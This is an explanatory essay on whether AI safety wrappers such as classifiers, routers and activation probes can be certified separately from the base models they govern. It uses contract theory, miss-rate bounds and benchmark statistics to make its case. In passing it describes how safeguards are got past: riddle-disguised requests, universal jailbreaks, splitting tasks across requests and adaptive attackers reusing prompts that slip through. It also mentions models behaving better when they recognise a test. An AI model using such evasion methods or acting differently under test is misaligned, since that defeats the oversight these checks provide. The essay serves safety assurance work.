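# Can Safety Wrappers Be Certified Separately from the AI Models They Govern?

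## What is a safety wrapper, and what would it mean to certify one separately?

A safety wrapper is a control layer that checks, blocks, redirects or limits an AI model's inputs or outputs. Engineers also call safety wrappers guardrails or safeguards. The trained model inside the wrapper is the base model. Public chatbots and coding assistants usually combine a large language model, which produces text in reply to text, with several smaller systems that determine which replies reach a given user. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API "wrapper-level filters". Both sort text into fixed categories such as self-harm or hate speech.

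Developers often update base models, either by training them further or by replacing them entirely. If an outside body could approve the wrapper once, and the approval held through every update, nobody would need to repeat the tests each time. Whether the approval can hold depends on what the wrapper consists of and what exactly the body certifies about it.

### One request through a deployed system

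Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic has published a lot about its wrapper. Suppose a user pastes in a web server's code and asks for a program that breaks into the server.

The request goes first to an input classifier. A classifier is a smaller automated system that labels a request or an output as allowed or not. The input classifier labels the user's text and never writes an answer. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Fable 5, says that automated checks run on every request and block activities such as building exploits and malware.

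The next component is the router, which decides which model answers. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable fallback model, and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's help pages, users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. For the later models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks some requests outright and sends others to a weaker model. It is also incorporating "account trust signals" into these safeguards, so the decision may depend on who is asking as well as on the text.

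Now suppose the user words the request innocently enough to pass. The base model then answers or declines, depending on its training. If it answers, an output classifier reads the reply as it is generated and can stop it midway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on Anthropic's method, paired an input classifier with an output classifier. This left a gap, because some replies make sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The model's reply looks whimsical on its own, but when read with the riddle, it describes how to make hydrochloric acid. They therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with its input. To save money, they also added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic and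 passes about a tenth of it to a more expensive one. Because its flags lead only to a second check, the first classifier can be allowed to flag many harmless exchanges.

OpenAI's wrapper for its GPT-5.6 models, described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), has a similar design with some different parts. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify the reply by type of threat and block it if the risk is high. The reasoner is slow, and OpenAI wrote in an earlier technical report that it sometimes runs such a reasoner alongside the conversation so that the user doesn't have to wait. The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have activation probes, which are classifiers that read the base model's internal numerical states instead of its text. When the probes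 detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check confirms or dismisses the suspicion.

The last part, later monitoring, takes an account's history and produces a decision about the account, usually long after the replies in question were sent. It is needed because a patient attacker can split a forbidden task into many harmless-looking requests, which no check on a single exchange will catch. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and its sibling models for 30 days partly for this reason. OpenAI looks for accounts that cross set risk thresholds, reviews them, and may restrict, suspend or ban them.

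### Refusals inside the model and outside it

A refusal policy is the set of rules on what a system declines to do. A developer can train the base model to follow it or have an outer layer enforce it, and most do both. The two methods look alike to the user, but they differ in how the policy can be removed or moved to another model.

On the same day as Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders. It also planned a version for biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic could offer these variants because the classifiers are AI systems separate from the model. A trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, mixed in with everything else the model has learned, so developers can't transfer it from one model to the next. They have to train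 it again, and the result differs.

OpenAI's figures show how much trained refusals can vary from one model to the next. On its tests of severe biology requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, while the share of harmless biology requests that the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a much larger change, with GPT-6 Astra refusing 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent.) A certificate for trained refusals would therefore apply to only one model, so only the outer layer is a candidate for separate approval.

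OpenAI already separates the wrapper from the model to some extent. It trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that both are less likely to fail on the same request, and it runs its standard tests of model behaviour with the production safeguards switched off. But a wrapper sometimes depends on how the model was trained. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk. An outer system flags the users, and the base model does the refusing. If that outer system were used with a model that lacked this training, flagging a user would not make the refusals stricter. Activation probes are also tied to a particular model, because they depend on its internal states. Wrappers differ a good deal in how closely they are tied to the models they govern.

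### Different schedules and different firms

The question matters in practice because companies don't build and retire the wrapper and the model together. Three weeks after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a newly trained cybersecurity classifier for it. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had rewritten the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. By then the fallback model had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anyone who had approved the wrapper in June would have found a rather different one nine weeks later, around a model with the same name.

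A new model can also run under a partly old wrapper. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reused an updated version of the topic classifier that had run with GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A lasting certificate would save the most work in cases like this.

The wrapper and the model often come from different companies. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a software agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and screened it with Meta's Llama Guard 3. Meta has no control over when OpenAI changes its models. Much of the appeal of mixing suppliers is convenience. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, observes that a team can add guardrails without retraining the model, update them independently, and apply one set of filters to many uses. The three work for a company in the AI governance business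 and think organisations rely on guardrails far too heavily, so they have an interest in the matter. But they are right that legal teams should ask what evidence exists that the guardrails work reliably, and with two suppliers it is unclear who should answer. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) reports that a working group convened by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and others found no well-developed scheme that would tell an auditor which party to approach to verify a given claim about an AI system.

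### Testing, validation, certification, conformity assessment

These words have settled meanings in other fields, though people use them loosely in discussions of AI. The standard vocabulary is *Conformity assessment* (2020), from ISO and IEC, the two bodies that write most international technical standards.

Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. ISO's example is a blood test, which determines whether a disease is present. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of cases and reported that it caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases and 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity cases. The wrapper's miss rates were therefore 5.2% and 19.4%.

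Validation uses objective evidence to confirm that something can plausibly meet the requirements of a specific intended use. For example, a kitchen thermometer that is off by a degree is accurate enough for cooking a roast but not for checking a child's fever.

Certification has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the standard's definition, a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". For example, a bakery that holds a food-safety certificate has had an outside body examine how it works and attest to what it found. A developer's own assurance is not certification, however thorough the tests behind it. A test result alone is not enough either, because a certifier needs requirements to certify against. Someone must first decide, for instance, whether a miss rate of 19.4% is acceptable.

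Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for showing that a thing meets stated requirements, and it includes all of the above. The maker may do it, or a customer, or an independent body. A toy maker that measures its own toys against a published limit for small parts is carrying out a conformity assessment, though nobody has certified anything. (In the EU's AI Act the term also names a specific legal procedure.)

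In ISO/IEC's terms, the "object" of an assessment is whatever the requirements apply to, which can be a product, a system, a design or a combination of these. A certificate could therefore in principle cover a wrapper alone or a wrapper together with its model, and the certifier has to specify which. Testers who mean to measure a model can unintentionally measure a wrapped system instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the wrapper refused some test prompts and rerouted others to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

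### Three claims behind one word

A firm that advertises a "certified" safety wrapper could mean at least three things, and each needs separate evidence.

The most modest claim is that the wrapper meets its own specification. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic has published a list that comes close to a specification. It runs from uses the classifiers should block, such as ransomware, to uses they should allow, such as installing security patches. A tester could assemble examples of each, run the classifiers on them and count the errors. For a classifier that reads only text, this needs no base model. But the specification depends partly on what other models can do. One use to be blocked is finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. When a rival releases a stronger model, some requests drop out of that category, although neither Fable 5 nor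 its wrapper has changed.

The claim also holds only if the wrapper is running, which a user of an online service normally cannot check. Jin and colleagues built a system that supplies cryptographic proof that the wrapper is running. In simulated attacks, it detected every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the proof or the reply. But in the same experiments, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of the unsafe content, and each unsafe reply it missed could still carry a valid proof. They warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety.

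A second, stronger claim is that a particular wrapper and model are safe together. This depends on the model's abilities. A wrapper that misses one in five harmful requests may be adequate for a model too weak to do much with them, but inadequate for a strong one. Safety also depends on what an attacker can get from the pair through repeated attempts, which a score on a fixed set of conversations does not measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked GPT-5.6 with its safeguards in place. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are techniques that work across many different forbidden requests. Finding them often took only hours, and the model's hacking ability seemed to remain intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific techniques before launch, and the institute expected to find more like them. Such results apply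 to a particular wrapper and model at the time they were tested.

The most ambitious claim is that the wrapper will keep any future model safe. If that were true, nobody would need to retest when the model changed, and some designs seem to offer this. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) calls for guardrails that operate independently of the models they monitor, with parts that engineers can test, replace and update separately. This is a sensible way to build guardrails, but it ensures only that the old wrapper will still fit and run with a new model. The wrapper may not recognise the harm that the new model can do.

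The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. A claim about models that nobody has built yet can therefore be validated at best. "Any future model" is also too broad for a certifier to say much about, since it includes models that write in ciphers new to the classifier. To certify something firmer, a certifier would have to specify which future models the certificate covers, in terms that someone could check when a new model arrives.

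## When does a result about a wrapper still hold for a different model?

Aircraft and car makers met a similar problem when they began to buy whole subsystems from suppliers. A supplier tests its part alone, but the maker needs the result to hold inside a vehicle the supplier has never seen. One solution is the assume-guarantee contract, a claim that a part will behave as promised if its surroundings meet stated conditions. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) works out the mathematics with these industries in mind, because manufacturers were finding errors late, when they put the subsystems together.

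### How a contract works

*Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) gives the example of a component that takes x and y and returns z. Its contract assumes that y is not zero and guarantees that z = x/y. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to the datasheets of electronic components. If a sensor's datasheet gives its accuracy between 0 and 70 degrees, the manufacturer does not guarantee that accuracy at 90 degrees.

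Formally, a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of runs, where a run is one complete history of what goes into the part and what comes out. A contains the runs in which the surroundings meet the conditions. G contains the runs in which the part behaves as promised. If M is the set of runs that the part can actually produce, the part satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

A part satisfies its contract if it does what its maker promised whenever the assumptions A hold. Its behavior when they don't hold doesn't count either way. For example, if a divider's contract assumes that y is nonzero, the divider can return 7 whenever y is zero and still satisfy the contract. So if an assumption fails in use, the certificate is still true, but nobody can conclude anything from it.

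A safety wrapper's guarantee depends on assumptions about its surroundings, which include the base model. If a new model meets those assumptions, the guarantee still holds and nobody has to test the wrapper again. Otherwise, the old result doesn't apply to the new pair.

Benveniste and colleagues also worked out when one contract can replace another. A contract "dominates" another if its assumptions are weaker and its guarantees stronger. Any part that satisfies the dominating contract also satisfies the other. For example, a contract to catch 99% of harmful outputs in English and French dominates a contract to catch 98% in English. A certificate for all future models would be a contract with no assumptions about the model. A wrapper that blocks every output could satisfy such a contract but would be useless, so a useful contract must also limit false positives, the harmless outputs that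 a wrapper blocks.

### A contract for an output classifier

Researchers have recently begun to write contracts for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service in the agent's surroundings supplies valid information about what the agent may pay out, and it guarantees that the agent stays within that limit. In a contract for a safety wrapper, the model is part of the surroundings, so the assumptions are about the model, which developers keep updating.

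Suppose a wrapper is a classifier that reads each output together with the request and blocks harmful outputs. Its contract could assume that every output passes through the classifier as ordinary English text before the user sees it, and that the model's harmful outputs resemble those in the test set in subject, style and format. Under these assumptions, the contract would guarantee that the classifier lets through at most 1% of harmful outputs. To guarantee anything about how much harmful output reaches users, the contract needs one more assumption, for instance that the model without the wrapper would produce harmful output on at most 1 request in 10,000. Harmful output would then reach a user on at most one request in a million.

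The wrapper's supplier can't make any of these assumptions true. Whoever deploys the system can check that every output goes through the classifier, but the other assumptions are statistical claims about the model. In contract theory, one component's guarantee can meet another's assumption. The model's developer could promise how often the model produces harmful output and what that output looks like. Combined with the wrapper's contract, that promise would give a result about the whole system, and only the promise would need a fresh check after an update. I know of no more attractive form of separate approval on paper, but in practice it is hard to define "resembles the test set" in a way that anyone could check.

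Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, avoid the problem by leaving the model's typical behavior out of the assumptions. They propose three layers of external guardrails for AI agents, each with a contract that holds with some probability. If the developer updates or replaces the model, they write, the structure of the contracts carries over, but someone has to estimate the probabilities again from fresh runs. This concession is significant because they want the layers to be certified separately. A certifier can include the dependence on the model in the assumptions, where it is hard to check, or in the probabilities, which requires retesting when the model changes.

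They also suggest a softer contract, in which a small breach of an assumption weakens the guarantee proportionately instead of voiding it. That would suit model updates well, since most updates change behaviour somewhat. But it requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another, and nobody yet has a suitable one for the meaning of text.

### Harm rate as a product

Let b be the share of requests on which the unguarded model would produce harmful output, and let m be the wrapper's miss rate on such output. Harm reaches the user only if the model produces it and the wrapper misses it, so

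harm rate = P(harmful output) × P(miss, given harmful output) = b × m.

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two events both happen. It doesn't require the model's failures and the wrapper's failures to be independent, because m counts misses only among harmful outputs. An update can change both numbers. The table uses invented figures to show the effect on a million requests.

| | b | m | Harmful outputs produced | Harmful outputs let through |
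|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| b rises | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| b and m both rise | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

In the middle row, the classifier performs exactly as certified, yet ten times as much harm gets through. The rise in b may be because the new model refuses less often, or because it succeeds at harmful tasks that the old one failed at. A new model can also lower b. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which should reduce b for such requests. A fall in b can hide a rise in m, so a good result for the whole system doesn't prove that the wrapper works as well as before.

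The value of m can change even when nobody has changed the classifier, because m is an average over many kinds of harmful output. Suppose a classifier misses 0.5% of harmful prose and 10.5% of harmful computer code. If code makes up 5% of the old model's harmful outputs, m is 1%. If that share rises to 45% with the new model, m rises to 5%, even though the classifier is no worse at catching either kind.

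Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested unchanged classifiers on responses from ten language models. They used the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses harmful responses or raises false alarms. Llama Guard 3 scored 60.0 on responses from Llama 2 and 91.2 on those from Starling. F1 also depends on how many harmful responses each model gave, so the miss rates may differ less than the scores do. Still, it would be rash to apply a figure measured on one model's outputs to another's.

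Some wrappers depend on the model more directly. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "guardian" model that adds a warning to risky requests instead of blocking them, so the base model still determines the response. A contract for such a wrapper would have to state both the guardian's detection rate and the rate at which the model follows warnings. If the guardian detects 99% of harmful requests and the model follows 95% of the warnings, the pair stops about 94% of those requests. An update that makes the model less likely to follow warnings would raise m even if the guardian's verdicts stayed the same.

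*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) divides the risk in a similar way. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In this one, an imaginary developer first estimates the risk from the model without safeguards, then works out how far the safeguards lower it. The developer starts with a version of the model it has trained to answer every request, so trained refusals count as safeguards. In b × m, trained refusals lower b instead. Either choice works, provided that testers use the same one for both numbers.

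They also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make b look too low. The forecast in their example covers only one month, an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer needs to respond to new attacks. A certificate meant to outlast several models would have to hold for much longer.

They measure safeguards by how much time an attacker must spend to get around them, which accounts for repeated attempts in a way that an average miss rate does not. Suppose an attacker can reword a request 100 times, the model complies each time, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the wrapper. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

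### How far the miss rate can move

If a classifier reads only text and stays the same when the model is updated, there is a mathematical bound on how much its miss rate m can change. It gives the same verdict on the same request and output, whichever model wrote the output. Let E be the set of harmful request-output pairs that it misses. The update changes how often pairs from E occur, but not E itself. If P is the distribution of harmful pairs with the old model and Q is the distribution with the new one, the miss rate changes from P(E) to Q(E).

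The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of cases:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of 10% means that replacing a tenth of the old cases would be enough to produce the new distribution. Since E is one of the sets S, the difference for E can't be larger than the largest difference, and so

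|new m − old m| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof is sound, but the bound is weak. If the distributions differ by 10%, m could rise from 1% to 11%. Out of 1,000 harmful outputs, 110 would then get through instead of 10. This would happen if the classifier missed all of the new cases and had caught all of the cases they replaced. To be sure from the bound alone that m stays below 2%, a certifier would need to know that the distributions differ by less than 1%.

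Bounds of this type come from the study of classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an early version by Ben-David and colleagues and two problems with it. One is that the distance can't be estimated from a finite sample without knowing something about the distributions. For example, two large collections of long text outputs may not have a single output in common, even if the same model wrote both, so a direct comparison would suggest that their distributions don't overlap at all.

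The survey's other criticism is that the bound ignores the kind of classifier involved. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) explains that the bound allows errors to fall on any set of cases, while a real classifier's errors are usually more restricted. In the example with prose and code, the distributions differ by 40%, so the bound allows m to reach 41%, but it actually reaches 5%. The miss rate was 0.5% for prose and 10.5% for code, so someone who knew both rates could have calculated that a 40% shift from prose to code would add only 4 percentage points. That calculation fails if the new model also produces a kind of harmful output that the testers never tried.

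The early version also includes a term for changes in the correct labels, which the simpler bound leaves out. The term matters for wrappers whose rules refer to what other models can do, such as Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier. When those models improve, E changes even though the classifier doesn't.

A certifier could ignore the distance and measure Q(E) directly by running the classifier on harmful outputs from the new model, but the lasting certificate was supposed to make such retests unnecessary. A result about an activation probe may not hold even if the two models produce similar text, because an update can shift the internal states that the probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that one unchanged probe's false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% on the same prompts.

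### A classifier that reads only the request

The best case for separate approval is an input classifier that receives the same requests before and after a model update. It runs before the model and doesn't use the model's output or internal states, so it blocks and passes exactly the same requests after the update. A test of how well it sorts those requests by fixed labels therefore remains valid.

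But a more capable model changes which requests are dangerous. Suppose that 100 of the million requests would have drawn harmful output from the old model, and that the classifier blocks 99 of them. With the new model, 1,000 requests would draw harmful output, the original 100 plus 900 others. One of the 900 might ask for weaknesses in an uploaded program, to which the old model gave generic advice and the new one gives a working attack. Testers had correctly labelled these 900 requests harmless for the old model. If the classifier passes all of them, 901 harmful outputs get through instead of 1, and m rises from 1% to 90.1%. The total variation distance here is 90%, so the bound on m is 91%, only slightly above the value in this example.

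Users also phrase their requests differently for a better model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or to versions of the more capable DALL-E 3, without telling them which. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer on average, and their pictures came closer to the target.

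The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. The change of model alone produced about half of the improvement, and the rest came from how people had adapted their prompts. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which suggests that someone testing a wrapper around the older model would have had little reason to try them. The task was harmless and involved pictures, so the even split may not apply to people seeking help with a cyberattack. But the participants adapted within one session of at most 25 minutes, so a certifier can hardly assume that requests will stay the same for long after a release.

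An unchanged classifier can become much less accurate when prompts are newly worded. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public test prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, although it may have seen some of the public prompts in training. Input filters also face a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, any input filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

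An input classifier is less affected by these changes if its rule doesn't depend on what the model can do. OpenAI's topic classifier is an example. A question about viruses is still about biology when the model improves, so the classifier should keep flagging it even if the answer has become dangerous. But the flag only sends the conversation to the safety reasoner, which has to evaluate the new model's replies.

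## What can be shown by testing a classifier alone?

A classifier that reads only text runs without the base model, so an outside laboratory can test it alone. The laboratory can score the classifier on a benchmark (a fixed collection of labelled examples), search for harmful text that gets through, or try to prove some of the classifier's properties mathematically. These methods concern the miss rate m and the false positives, but they don't measure b, the rate at which the governed model would produce harmful output, so they can supply only one factor of b × m.

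### Benchmark scores

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or harmful. Others were general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers asked to do the same.

On plainly worded requests, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one of the best systems, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.0%. But the test left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to classify. When the researchers disguised the requests as jailbreaks, every specialised jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, so a certificate that gave only its detection rate would be misleading.

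An earlier benchmark from the same project, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), found that none of five commercial systems was good enough for high-stakes use, and that general-purpose models did better. By 2026 the specialised systems had caught up with general-purpose models on plain requests, but not on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues also found that newer general-purpose models mostly raise fewer false alarms but rarely catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of the jailbreaks, while the older GPT-5.2 caught 90.5%. So a firm that uses a general-purpose model as its classifier can miss more attacks after upgrading that model, even if the governed model stays the same.

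The way researchers build a benchmark can also distort the scores. In a first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. The researchers had used a modified Mistral model to write some of the test examples, and they suspected that the small model was picking up on that model's style. After they paraphrased those examples, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

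The tests of output filters have a related weakness. All the harmful replies came from one model, and a second model paraphrased them. The best filters caught 94% to 96% of these replies, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the figure could be quite different for replies from another model.

### Unfamiliar data

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out examples from the same sources as its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used a harder test. He gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, trained a classifier on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

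He measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. This means the classifiers put about 88 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order, instead of 4. On three other models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

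One likely reason is that many datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier can then score well by learning to treat anything that resembles an office email as harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

These classifiers were activation probes, so the size of the gap may differ for classifiers that read text. Fomin also tested some text classifiers, including Llama Guard, which caught 97.4% of the openly harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks. Its miss rate therefore depends on the mix of openly harmful requests and jailbreaks, as in the earlier example of prose and code.

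*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that other guard models, like Qwen3Guard-8B in the previous section, were less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones. The drops range from 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to 45.6 for WildGuard-7B. They are hard to compare, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, against only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that blocks almost nothing is right about the harmless prompts, so it scores much higher on the public set. Judging by the reported totals, Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in either set, so its 26-point drop probably reflects mostly the different mix of prompts.

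Qwen3Guard really did do worse on the new prompts. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones. The exact figure for the new prompts is uncertain because there are few of them and the author wrote them all himself. Even so, a certifier probably could not rely on the score from the public prompts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes at all in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of catching all of n independent harmful examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

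(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for n above 30.

To show that a classifier's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 harmful examples and no misses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number as 2,995, and almost 30,000 for a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. Most benchmarks are far smaller. BELLS-O has 1,100 harmful requests, so a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below about 0.27%. It has 100 requests in each category of harm, so a perfect score in the category that includes biological and chemical weapons would show only that the miss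 rate there is below about 3%.

The rule also assumes independent examples, but benchmark writers often make many variants of one request. One jailbreak set in BELLS-O, for example, has 9,069 prompts made from 11 requests. If a classifier catches one variant, it will probably catch the others, so each new variant adds less information than an independent example would. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of examples by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of variants per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per request and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 examples provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

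A classifier that misses a few examples can still get a certificate, but the upper bound on its miss rate is higher. Three misses in 3,000 tests give an upper bound of about 0.26%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to certify a general-purpose model that acts as a classifier. The user chooses the highest acceptable miss rate. The method then tests many versions of the model's instructions, keeps those whose upper bound is within that limit, and picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. If no version passes, it issues no certificate.

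They also correct for the number of versions, because testing more versions makes it more likely that a poor one passes by luck. With 20 versions and 95% confidence overall, each version has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes about 6,000 clean tests instead of the 3,000 needed for a single version. In experiments on four datasets, the certified versions stayed within the chosen limit on new examples from the same dataset.

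This is the most usable certificate for a stand-alone classifier so far, since it gives a miss rate and a confidence level. But it assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test examples. Kaur points out that a clean test on one distribution gives no bound on another unless the tester can say how the two are related.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker searches for requests that the classifier misses, rather than drawing requests at random. If it misses 1 harmful request in 1,000, the attacker can learn from each refusal until one gets through, then reuse that request and share it. Nearly all of the attacker's later requests get through, even though the certified rate of 1 in 1,000 was correct for the test distribution. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences.

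A tester can measure resistance to such attackers by hiring some. The rule of three still applies, but Kaur argues that a trial has to be a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has completed one trial. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is about 26%. Getting it below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent campaigns, all of them failures, which is more than anyone will fund.

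A few campaigns can still be good evidence if the attackers break weak classifiers much more often than strong ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak classifiers and 10% of strong ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a strong classifier as against a weak one. If it instead breaks 85% of strong classifiers, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a strong one. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the principle. To measure a real team's rates, a tester would have to give it classifiers already known to be weak or strong, and developers almost never report doing this.

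Some attacks are also hard to test without the base model. Waibl and colleagues left out prompts optimised by a program, because such prompts are tied to the model the program was attacking. When a disguised request gets past a classifier tested alone, the tester can't tell whether the model would have understood it and given a useful answer. The UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 by attacking the model and its safeguards together.

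### Proofs about a classifier

A proof could in principle cover every input of a given kind, including ones that no tester has thought of. In May 2026, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues attempted such a proof in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for classifiers that detect toxic language. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

The main difficulty is that nobody can define the set of all harmful texts, so the researchers worked with each classifier's internal numbers instead. A classifier first turns a text into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Its last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 prompts known to be harmful through each classifier and drew regions around the resulting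 points.

The deterministic certificate covers a box, or several boxes around clusters of points, and guarantees that every point inside scores above the threshold. This is easy to check because the lowest score is always at a corner. For example, suppose a classifier computes 2x − y over a box where x runs from 1 to 3 and y from 0 to 4. The lowest value is at x = 1 and y = 4, where the sum is −2 and the score is about 0.12. If 0.12 is above the threshold, the certificate holds for the whole box.

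The researchers fitted one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the points. The probabilistic certificate states what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold.

None of the three classifiers received a deterministic certificate, and the probabilistic results depended on the threshold. The balanced threshold in the table trades off misses against false positives, while the strict threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in a separate test.

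| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught, of 100 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 100 | Share certified |
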